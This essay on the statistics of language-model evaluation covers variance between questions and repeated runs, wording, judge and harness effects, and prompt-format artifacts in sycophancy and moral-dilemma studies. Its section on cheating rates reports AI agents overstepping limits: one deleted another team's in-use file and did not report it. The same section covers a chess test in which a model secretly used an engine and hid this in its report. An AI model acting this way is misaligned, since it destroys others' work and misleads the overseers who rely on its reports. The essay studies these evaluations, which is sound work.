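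The study was also poorly suited to detecting small effects. The team calculated that, after allowing for the correlation, the study had a 33% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The true chance is probably higher, because the calculation ignores the advantage of using the same abstracts in every tier. But neighbouring tiers differed by less than one point, and a study that could easily miss a five-point difference provides very little evidence about whether a one-point difference is real.

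The published results contain a hint of bias. The reanalysis compares the top and bottom tiers only with the middle one. Comparing them with each other gives an odds ratio of 1.07/0.94, or about 1.14. Since each tier has ten universities and the same abstracts, the standard error should be about the same as for the other comparisons, which puts the p-value close to 0.05. This is weak evidence, especially for a comparison chosen after seeing the results, but "no evidence" is an overstatement.

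Later studies with other materials did find bias. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, 2025) reports that revealing the authors' identities reduced a model's recommendations to reject by about 25%, although the manuscripts were identical. Authors with low-prestige affiliations faced more rejections despite receiving nearly the same quality scores. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) changed the author details on papers and consistently found strong bias towards highly ranked institutions. These results don't show that GPT-3.5 was biased in the original experiment, but they do show that the question was still open after the first result lost its significance.

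### Cheating rates in 25 scenarios

The difference between counting answers and counting stimuli also matters for current safety tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

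OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. At least some scenarios must have more than one variant, because a score of 4.1% is impossible with 125 equally weighted runs.

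The runs show how a model behaves in these scenarios, but five runs of a variant can easily miss rare behaviour. An agent that cheats one time in ten has a 59% chance of not cheating in any of five runs, so more runs would help anyone worried about occasional lapses on a known task.

The number of scenarios limits how much we can infer from the average about other tasks. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 25 scenarios had 20 runs, and that a model cheated in 4% of the 500 runs. If it cheated in about 4% of runs in every scenario, the ICC would be close to 0, the effective sample size would be about 500, and the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. If it instead cheated in all 20 runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, the ICC would be 1, the effective sample size would be 25, and the standard error would be 3.9 points.

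Both models would have the same score, but they pose different risks to someone choosing an agent. The first might cheat on any task, though rarely. The second always cheats on one kind of task and is reliable on the rest, so its rate in practice depends on how often users give it that kind of task.

Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the interval accounts for the choice of scenarios, the model's scores on individual scenarios have a standard deviation of about 8 points. With an average of 4.1%, that would mean the model cheated little or not at all in most scenarios and much more in a few.

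Each of the 25 scenarios can contribute at most four points to a model's average, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them. Its high score is therefore very unlikely to be due to one odd scenario. But the gap of 3.3 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could come entirely from one scenario in which Opus usually cheats and Astra doesn't. Replacing that scenario might remove the gap, however many runs had confirmed it.

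The wording of a scenario can change the result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on its ability to play chess and left a chess program available. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final report. Hoang thought a model might reasonably count its tools as part of its ability, so he added a definition of "your own ability" that asked Astra to rely on its own thinking. Astra then used the program in none of five games. If the definition had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that the five games without the program were exactly the five with the definition. Pooling all 25 games would give a rate of 80%, but the rate was 100% under the first prompt and 0% under the second.

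Scenarios from the same environment may also partly repeat one another by using the same tools or the same style of instructions. If the ICC among scenarios from one environment were 0.5, and the 25 scenarios were spread evenly over the 11 environments, they would count as about 15 separate scenarios.

Even 25 unconnected scenarios can miss a serious problem. If a model always cheats on a kind of task that makes up a tenth of all tasks, and never cheats on others, a random sample of 25 tasks has a 7% chance of including none of that kind. The model would then score 0% however many times Gray Swan ran the test. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge which kinds of task are missing.

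## How much precision more runs can buy

Four extra runs of the arithmetic test gave the evaluator about as much information about everyday arithmetic as 11 extra questions would have, according to the design-effect calculation. Even unlimited runs would have given only as much as about 14 extra questions. This limit depends on how much of the variance lies between questions, and on whether the evaluator is estimating one model's score or the difference between two models' scores.

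### The variance of a repeated score

Suppose an evaluator asks a model N questions, R times each. In the formulas below, "between" and "within" stand for the between-stimulus and within-stimulus variances.

If the evaluator averages R answers to each question, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the within-stimulus variance falls to within/R. The question is just as hard every time, so the between-stimulus variance doesn't change. Averaging over N independently chosen questions then divides everything by N:

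variance of the score = (between + within/R) / N

As R grows, the variance approaches between/N and can't go below it. A single run has a variance of (between + within)/N, so repetition can reduce the variance at most by a factor of

variance ceiling = 1 + within/between

This is the same as 1/ICC, which comes to 1.14 for the earlier version of the arithmetic test.

Take a version of the arithmetic test in which the model is a little less consistent than before, with a between-stimulus variance of 0.15 and a within-stimulus variance of 0.05. The ceiling is 1.33. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, depends on the design:

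| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one run | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 100 questions, five runs | 500 | 4.0 points |
| 100 questions, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 500 questions, one run | 500 | 2.0 points |

Running the original 100 questions four more times reduces the standard error by about a tenth. Adding 400 new questions instead takes the same number of answers and reduces it by more than half. One run of 133 questions would be as precise as unlimited runs of the original 100.

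The ceiling applies only to generalized accuracy. For accuracy on these 100 questions, the between-stimulus term disappears and the variance is within/(N × R). The standard error is 2.2 points after one run and 1.0 after five, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, rewrite the formula for a fixed budget of B answers spread over N questions. The variance becomes between/N + within/B. Because B is fixed, only adding questions lowers the variance, so it is best to use as many as possible before repeating any. If the between-stimulus variance is five times the within-stimulus variance, spreading 400 answers over 100 questions instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68%. Using 400 questions, with one answer each, would lower it by a further 47%.

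The same paper also gives a standard error formula that divides by the total number of answers, as if they were all independent. For five runs of the arithmetic test, this formula gives 2.0 points instead of 4.0, which contradicts the paper's own decomposition.

### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used real data to measure the ceiling on the precision that repeated runs can add. In March 2026, the researchers collected the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They gave each problem to 16 models from five providers, running each model five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. LeetCode's own judge tested every program. The researchers dropped one problem because of missing replies, which left 15,840 results.

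With the detailed prompt, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 1.34. These figures leave out two models whose settings differed from the rest. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 14% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 23%. More runs had little random variation to remove, because on average a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

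The researchers also tested treating all 495 results for a model as independent. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of the time, this pooled interval was 8.6 points wide. It should be 18.2 points wide for a claim about new problems and 4.1 for a claim about these 99. The median model's pooled interval was also about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. In simulations with a known true score, pooled 95% intervals contained that score only 60% to 72% of the time.

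Much of the leaderboard's order was also uncertain. For 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models, the difference in scores was not statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. The top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%, could have ranked differently on another set of similar problems.

These results come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Researchers who study repeated sampling commonly use 0.6 to 1.0, where answers vary more and the ceiling is likely to be higher. Most of the problems were also either easy or very hard for a given model, and more problems of medium difficulty would raise the ceiling too. The ceiling hardly changed between the two prompts, but they differed mainly in how detailed the instructions were.

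The ceiling may also be higher for stronger models. The four that scored above 80% all had ceilings above 1.5, although the estimates for individual models are imprecise.

### Variation that neither questions nor runs reduce

The formula so far leaves out the wording. If all the questions share one template and it happens to suit the model, it raises the score in every run, and new questions in the same template get the same advantage. Only averaging over several templates reduces this variation. With V wordings, and leaving out interactions, the formula becomes

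variance of the score = between/N + wording/V + within/(N × V × R)

Suppose arithmetic scores vary across equally clear templates with a standard deviation of 3 points. Including this variation, the standard error after five runs with one template is 5.0 points instead of 4.0. With 10,000 questions, it would still be 3.0 points, and more questions or runs could not reduce it further.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) extends this formula with terms for the judge model, the temperature and the interactions between factors, and calls the result "total evaluation error". An evaluator estimates the terms from a small pilot study, then uses them to predict which design change would reduce the error most.

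Messing tested this approach on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, by comparing three ways to use the same budget. The first asked each question three times with a single template. The second also used a single template but asked each question only once, so it could cover more questions. The third, the planned allocation, also added questions first, then added new wordings after using all 200 questions in the pool.

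Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the planned allocation, depending on the budget, because two-thirds of the calls repeated a question. At larger budgets, the planned allocation had about half the error of asking each question once, which stopped improving once every question had been used. By then, the choice of questions probably contributed little to the error, so wording accounted for more of the remaining error.

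Terms involving wording made up only 2.7% of the total variance in that study, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates. Messing excluded a fifth template, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer and so led to many cut-off replies. Including it and marking those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. It was reasonable to exclude a defective template from a study of equally good ones, but the size of the wording term depends on which templates an evaluator accepts.

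On AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, the choice of judge model affected scores far more than the wording of the judges' instructions. Three judge models rated 141 replies from four other models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but a further 12.4% came from wording affecting some judges differently from others.

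Repeated runs added very little precision. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing the wordings to five and running everything eight times would cost 120 times as much as using one judge and one wording, for a further reduction of only 5%.

The AILuminate result concerns the instructions to the judges. The judges rated the same replies throughout, so the result doesn't show how much the four models' behaviour would have changed if Messing had reworded the questions the models were asked.

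In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), collecting new replies from the tested models produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as running the judges again. The same three judges marked the replies each time, so the comparison measured how consistent they were with themselves. This doesn't conflict with the AILuminate result, where judges were consistent with themselves but disagreed with one another. In both studies, running the same judges again was a poor use of money.

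High agreement between runs can hide variation between models and prompt wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data in which three models rate 120 pieces of writing by English learners. Each model uses four wordings of the same marking instructions and runs each wording five times. With the model and wording fixed, the ratings have a reliability of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. If differences between models and wordings also count as error, the reliability of a single rating is 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and unlimited runs would raise it to only 0.80. Kishore chose the variances, so the example illustrates the arithmetic rather than the behaviour of any real model.

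### Comparing two models on the same questions

Many evaluators care less about a score than about whether one model or prompt is better than another. If both are tested on the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels out its difficulty. This seems to remove the between-stimulus variance, and with it the limit on how much precision repeated runs can add.

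Much of the variance does cancel, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends paired comparisons for this reason. But only shared difficulty cancels. If A and B are the two models or prompts,

variance of the difference = (interaction + within A/R + within B/R) / N

The interaction is the variance across questions in A's true advantage over B. It is zero only if A has the same advantage on every question. Repeating the comparison on the same questions, however many times, can't reduce the variance of the estimated difference below interaction/N.

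The sentence "Check your answer before you give it" provides an example. Suppose that 20 of the 100 arithmetic questions contain an irrelevant number. The new sentence raises the model's chance of success by 30 percentage points on those and makes no difference to the other 80. The average improvement is 6 points, and the interaction is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3², or 0.0144. If the other variances are 0.15 and 0.05 for both templates, as before, the standard errors of the difference are:

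| Runs of each template | Separate sets of 100 questions | Same 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.3 points | 3.4 points |
| Five | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 5.5 points | 1.2 points |

Repetition helps much more when both templates use the same questions. A 6-point improvement is less than two standard errors after one run, so it could easily be luck, but it is more than three standard errors after five runs.

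Unlimited runs would give a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 8.4 points for similar questions. But if only 2% of users' questions contain an irrelevant number, the sentence will improve the model's score by 0.6 points.

The interaction also limits the chance of detecting a real improvement. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes a similar limit for psychology experiments with too few stimuli. If the new sentence raised arithmetic scores by 2 points on average, and its effect varied as much between questions as in the example, the evaluator would have at most a 38% chance of finding a significant difference on 100 questions.

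Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same limit for participants. Having each person take part in both conditions removes differences between people in average performance from the error, but leaves differences in how they respond to the change in condition. With only one observation per person in each condition, researchers can't separate those remaining differences from ordinary noise. An evaluator who runs each template once has the same problem. Repeated runs solve it, and can show whether an improvement is spread across the questions or concentrated in a few.

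*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with 198 questions. In that example, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference that a paired comparison can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repetition would reduce it only to about 6.6.

An interaction can also involve the software around a model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 tasks that they carry out by typing commands. The intervals on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at those tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses (the system prompt, tools and control program that turn a model into an agent). Some models did relatively better in one harness than in another, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. After Messing allowed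 for it and for the choice of tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. More attempts in a single harness would have narrowed the original intervals without showing that the models' relative performance depended on the harness.

### When repeated answers pay

Other sets of questions can have a higher ceiling than the coding problems. If a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, the between-stimulus variance is 1/12 and the within-stimulus variance is 1/6, which gives a ceiling of 3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that, in this case, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half.

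Some real benchmarks come close to this. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) collected 50 answers to each question from four open models at a temperature of 0.7. On 756 difficult reasoning problems, repetition halved the standard error of Ministral 8B's score, from about 1.8 points to 0.9. On easier school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B's standard error fell only from about 0.6 to 0.45, because the model got most questions consistently right or consistently wrong.

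Their data also contain more variation between runs than the formula can explain. On the 1,319 school mathematics problems, the formula predicts a gap of about 3 points between the best and worst of 50 runs for both Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The actual gap was 3.1 points for Ministral and 18.6 points for Llama. The formula assumes that chance affects each question independently, so Llama's larger gap probably came from a fault that affected many questions in the same run. A single run might not have revealed this fault.

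Agents can also have high ceilings. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time on the 26 hardest questions and had an ICC of 0.30. This gives a ceiling of about 3.3, so repetition could reduce the standard error from about 4.9 points to 2.7. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, and its ceiling was about 1.6. A newer model may therefore need fewer repeats on the same questions.

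*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* makes a broader case for repeated runs, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question usually exceeded the variation due to the choice of questions. This is probably because models trained on similar data in similar ways tend to do badly on the same questions, so the gap between their expected scores changes little from question to question.

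Repeated runs can increase precision substantially. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per question. Pairing or repetition alone reduces this to 8 points, and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4. In another comparison, of two versions of a model tracked as they trained from the same starting point, the choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as the variation between answers to the same question. More answers per question could therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most about 37, and 36 answers per question would cut the standard error to roughly a quarter.

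These results are compatible with the ceiling of 1.34 on the coding problems, because that ceiling was for the scores of single models, while the large gains came from comparing similar models. Pairing helps less when two models have different strengths. The coding study's comparisons were already paired, and they still failed to separate 12 of the 15 neighbours.

Temperature also accounts for some of the disagreement. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what a program does, most of the variation came from differences between answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

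Lowering the temperature can therefore move variance to where repetition can't reduce it. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With greedy decoding, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above 50% and always fails where it was below. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* points out, this removes the within-stimulus variance but triples the between-stimulus variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs would then all agree, but even unlimited runs would leave three times as much variance as at the original temperature.

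A difference can be measured precisely and still not matter in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of two models, one that is right 60% of the time on every question and one that is right 90% of the time. Repeated runs would show a clear difference, but a user who took the majority answer from many attempts would get nearly perfect results from both. With enough runs, even a difference between 60% and 61% becomes significant. The evidence for large gains in precision comes only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis did not adjust for groups of related questions.

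### When questions cost more than answers

New questions are the better use of a fixed number of answers, but someone has to write and check them. Suppose each question costs c_q to produce and each answer costs c_a, so that N questions with R answers each cost N × (c_q + R × c_a). For a given budget, the variance is lowest when

R = √[(within/between) × (c_q/c_a)]

In the arithmetic test, the variance within questions is a third of the variance between them. If a question costs $3 to write and check, which is 75 times the 4 cents an answer costs, the best number of runs per question is five. A budget of $320 pays for 100 questions with five answers each, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points. With one answer each, the same budget would pay for only 105 questions, and the standard error would be 4.4 points. If the questions already existed and were free to use, one answer to each would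 be best.

On the coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* calculates that repeated runs become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Five runs are best when a problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer. The exact number of runs matters little, because five runs give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would if problems cost ten times that amount, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth of it.

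Cost helps explain why the AI Security Institute ran its models so many times on one simulated company network. The median run cost $168, and building another hardened network would presumably cost far more. But nobody can estimate the between-stimulus variance from only one network.

An evaluator who has many questions but doesn't know the ceiling can estimate it with a small pilot. The pilot needs at least two runs, because one run isn't enough to distinguish luck from difficulty. In the coding study, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the ceiling on the other half with an average error of 0.18 to 0.27. That is accurate enough to tell a ceiling of 1.3 from one of 3, and so to decide whether to add runs or questions.

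## How far results move when the stimuli change

Researchers measure how much a result depends on its stimuli by changing the stimuli, since more runs with the same ones can't show this. They may change the labels, order or format of the answer options, reword the question, or write new questions or scenarios. The effects range from almost nothing to a complete reversal of the result, sometimes within one study.

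### Sycophancy in three settings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's opinion even when the user is wrong. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) measured how long models resist a user who keeps disagreeing over five turns. In the debate setting, the model had to defend one side of a question, and the user disagreed four times, always in the same words. In a second setting, the user's question took a stereotype for granted, and later messages defended it with personal experience, other people's experience and supposed evidence. In the third, the question contained a false factual assumption. GPT-4o judged whether each reply kept to the right position. The score is the average number of turns the model held out, up to five.

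The team then compared four prompts on 11 models. One told the model that it was an independent thinker, and another told it to answer as "Andrew", an independent thinker. The other two added an instruction to these, such as to ignore the user's opinions. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across the four prompts for five of the models.

| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False assumptions |
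|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.83 to 4.91 | 1.49 to 2.97 | 3.04 to 3.31 |
| o3-mini | 4.93 to 4.95 | 2.51 to 3.95 | 2.97 to 3.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.44 to 4.75 | 2.69 to 3.95 | 3.06 to 3.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.36 to 4.24 | 2.60 to 3.28 | 1.74 to 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.10 to 4.02 | 0.70 to 1.51 | 1.75 to 1.96 |

At the study's threshold of p < 0.005, the choice of prompt made a significant difference for 6 of the 11 models in debates, for all 11 on stereotypes and for none on false assumptions. In debates, the three proprietary models held out almost to the end under every prompt, which left little room for a prompt to help. On stereotypes, changing the prompt helped the same three models hold out more than a turn longer, so their stability in debates was not a general property.

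The team also ran two smaller models with three random seeds each. On average, two seeds gave matching responses 94% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 92% for Qwen2.5 14B. But the team compared seeds only on false assumptions, where the prompts made no significant difference either, so the comparison is not evidence that results were steadier across runs than across prompts. Seeds might have agreed less often in the other two settings.

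Even on false assumptions, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that prompts don't matter. The judge agreed with human annotators on 81% of replies in these tests, compared with 98% in debates, and its mistakes would make a real difference harder to detect. A larger change to the question also had a clear effect. When a model had failed to point out a false assumption, the researchers asked it directly whether the assumption was true. The models they checked called it false in 51% to 75% of cases.

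The four prompts gave different instructions, which the team wrote to reduce sycophancy. Their effect shows that a sycophancy score depends on both the model and its instructions, but rewording a prompt without changing its meaning might change the score less.

### New labels on old dilemmas

A model's preference between two options should not depend on whether they are called "(A)" and "(B)" or "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this on an earlier study by Takemoto, who had asked language models which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. He drew conclusions about whether the models favour the young over the old, people over pets, and so on.

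Oh and Demberg first repeated Takemoto's experiment on Llama 2 7B, using 50,000 scenarios from his generator with his wording and settings, and got virtually identical results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences almost completely reversed, and it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

A model that ignored the content of the options still appeared to have moral preferences because Takemoto's program had not balanced the scenarios. In choices between people and pets, for example, the option that saved the pets came first about 75% of the time, so a model that always chose the second option would seem to favour people. The repeat reproduced this stimulus artifact because it used the same generator and labels.

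The researchers then wrote a balanced set of scenarios and presented it in 16 formats. The formats combined the two kinds of label with changes such as a different separator, a question mark or a reversed order. As a control, they gave the models clear-cut scenarios in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

| Model | Answers that changed, "Case" labels | Answers that changed, letter labels | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 formats | Correct in clear-cut scenarios, "Case" / letter labels |
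|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% | 90% / 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% | 88% / 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% | 94% / 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% | 99% / 94% |

Some of these changes must be due to chance because the temperature was 0.6, and the researchers did not repeat the original format for comparison. Four small changes each altered 11% to 12% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, perhaps mostly because of sampling. If the model gave its usual answer to each dilemma 94% of the time, two runs with the same format would differ on about 11% of dilemmas, and 16 runs would all agree on about 37%. The actual figure was only 12.6%, so the format must have mattered too. Reversing the labels so that "Case 2" came first changed 37% of the answers.

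Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. Their results more clearly support the narrower claim that Takemoto's method can't reveal stable preferences in most of these models. A person with no view on whether to save two men or two women might also choose differently each time and still reason well about other moral questions.

### Thirty-two ways to ask which set is closer

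Moral dilemmas are unusually hard questions, but label and order effects also appear in simpler tasks. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied five features of the prompt:

- whether the labels were letters or symbols
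- which label came first
- which set came first
- whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

Each of the five features had two versions, giving 2⁵ = 32 prompts. The researchers used every prompt with each of 180 groups of sets. Because each set appeared equally often in each position and with each label, a model that judged only the content would choose the first option half the time and label B half the time. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time and B over C 74% of the time. It chose B 92% of the time with the most biased combination, in which the prompt labelled the sets A, B and C in that order and asked for the closer one.

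The temperature was zero, so a repeated run would probably have given almost the same figures. An evaluator who used only that combination could have taken this agreement as strong evidence about the sets.

Changing one feature also altered the effect of another. Replacing letters with symbols nearly removed GPT-4's preference for one label, which fell from 74% to 54%. But the model then chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54% with letters. Asking for an explanation weakened both biases in GPT-4 but strengthened GPT-3's preference for the first option. With one combination of symbols, Llama 3.1 chose the same label 99% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a format that is neutral for one model will be neutral for another.

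### Paraphrases, typing errors and padding

Changes to the wording itself have had smaller effects in some studies and large ones in others. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three well-known benchmarks, using randomly drawn versions of the prompts. The models' score ranges overlapped so much that someone could often choose a prompt to support a particular ranking.

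These results don't show how much of the variation came from paraphrasing, because the multiple-choice prompts also varied in the order, labels and spacing of the options. Sampling added some variation too, because the team ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1. One benchmark had only 198 questions, so chance alone could give its scores a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) separated the kinds of change and included more recent models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways they judged would not change the right answers. For each kind of change, the table gives the largest fall in accuracy that any version caused, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

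| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, odd spacing and other damage to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or emotional phrases | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered every model's accuracy, whereas paraphrases made little difference to any model except GPT-5. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive than usual. They also suggest that the paraphrases may have been unusually easy to read because GPT-4o wrote them. Taking the worst version of each kind exaggerates the typical fall in accuracy, since the version with the lowest score is more likely to have had an unlucky run.

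Typing errors and paraphrases also test different things. Typing errors make questions harder to read, and so worse tests of the same ability. A lower score on those questions therefore doesn't show that the original score was an artifact, though it does matter to a company whose customers type carelessly. A lower score on clear paraphrases would cast more doubt on the original score.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points when school science questions were paraphrased. The paper takes this as a sign that high scores may partly reflect memorisation. But it leaves more faithful paraphrases to future work, so some of the rewordings may have made the questions harder. In *Brittlebench*, even the small open models lost at most 1.2 points on average from paraphrasing. *PentestEval* (2025), a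 benchmark for finding and exploiting security weaknesses, compared one paraphrase of each template with the original on three models. Some individual measures changed, but the main conclusions stayed the same.

### How much of the variance belongs to the prompt?

Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in whether answers were correct into a part that comes from some questions being consistently harder than others and a part that comes from answers changing between versions of the same question. The second part was roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. On MMLU, it was more than half across all the models.

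Messing obtained a much smaller figure for wording on the same benchmark, 2.7%, but used four clear templates, whereas *Brittlebench* included typing errors and padding. *Brittlebench* also ran each version only once, so its figure for the prompt includes any variation that would have occurred even if the prompt had stayed the same. *Brittlebench* therefore treats the figure as an upper limit.

The same problem affects its result on rankings. A single kind of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Any swap counted, even one between models with almost equal scores, and repeating the original prompts might also have produced some swaps. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks probably changed the order more than a repeat would have. With this padding and no worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67,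 compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or extra spaces around punctuation.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, avoided this problem by repeating every prompt 100 times. They gave each of 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas.

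| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Prompts suiting some models better than others | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of one model with one prompt | 11% | 34% |

Most of the prompt's effect on originality came from prompts that asked for something different. Telling a model that it was the most creative person on the planet raised the average from 3.49 to 3.89. Four minor variations, including a rewording and a version full of spelling mistakes, averaged between 3.48 and 3.63. The averages for the plain prompt and these four had about a seventh of the variance of the averages for all ten prompts, and less variance than single runs of the same prompt. Someone who ran each prompt once could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of such small changes in wording.

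The rewording raised the average originality of all 12 models, so the researchers are not quite right to describe the minor variations as on a par with the original. The rewording also asked for ideas "that go beyond typical uses", so it may have worked as an instruction rather than a paraphrase. The misspelt version asked for the same thing as the original, and its average was only 0.01 lower.

A factor that explains little of the variance can also have a large effect. The choice of prompt explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, yet the "most creative person" prompt cut the average from 58 to 20, a difference that a user of one model would have noticed immediately. The share was small because the number of ideas varied widely between models, from about 11 per reply to more than 150, and also varied a lot between runs.

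### New items can keep an old artifact

Results often change more with the choice of items than with random variation between runs, as they did for the LeetCode coding problems. Testing with new items is therefore demanding, but it can reveal an artifact only if the new items lack whatever caused it.

In a second experiment, Brucks and Toubia replaced the sets with single words and generated 5,400 new groups. GPT-4 still chose the first option 64% of the time and label B 67% of the time. The biases persisted despite a complete change of content because they came from the format. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference, but telling Llama 3.1 the same thing made it favour the second option instead of the first.

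The balanced scenarios that Oh and Demberg wrote removed the cause of the artifact. Results for several models, including GPT-4, differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. Two small OLMo models chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time, but the balanced scenarios kept this habit from looking like a preference on many of the characteristics. A new set of scenarios from the original generator would have repeated the imbalance and probably reproduced the original findings.

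Changing the type of scenario can change which model looks best. In the sycophancy study, o3-mini held out longest in debates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on stereotypes and DeepSeek-R1 on false assumptions. Among the 11 models tested in all three settings with the standard prompt, Gemma 2 9B ranked ninth in debates, third on stereotypes and tenth on false assumptions. The rank correlation between debates and stereotypes was about 0.47. An evaluator who used only one setting might still describe the result as a measure of sycophancy in general. Switching to new debates would be a smaller change and might leave the ranking much the same, but the study doesn't test this.

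The study of creativity has a similar limit. All 12,000 replies were about a plastic bottle, so its 100 runs per prompt can't show whether the same models would be most original if the object were a brick. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that the choice of object has little effect on scores, but recommends checking this with other objects.

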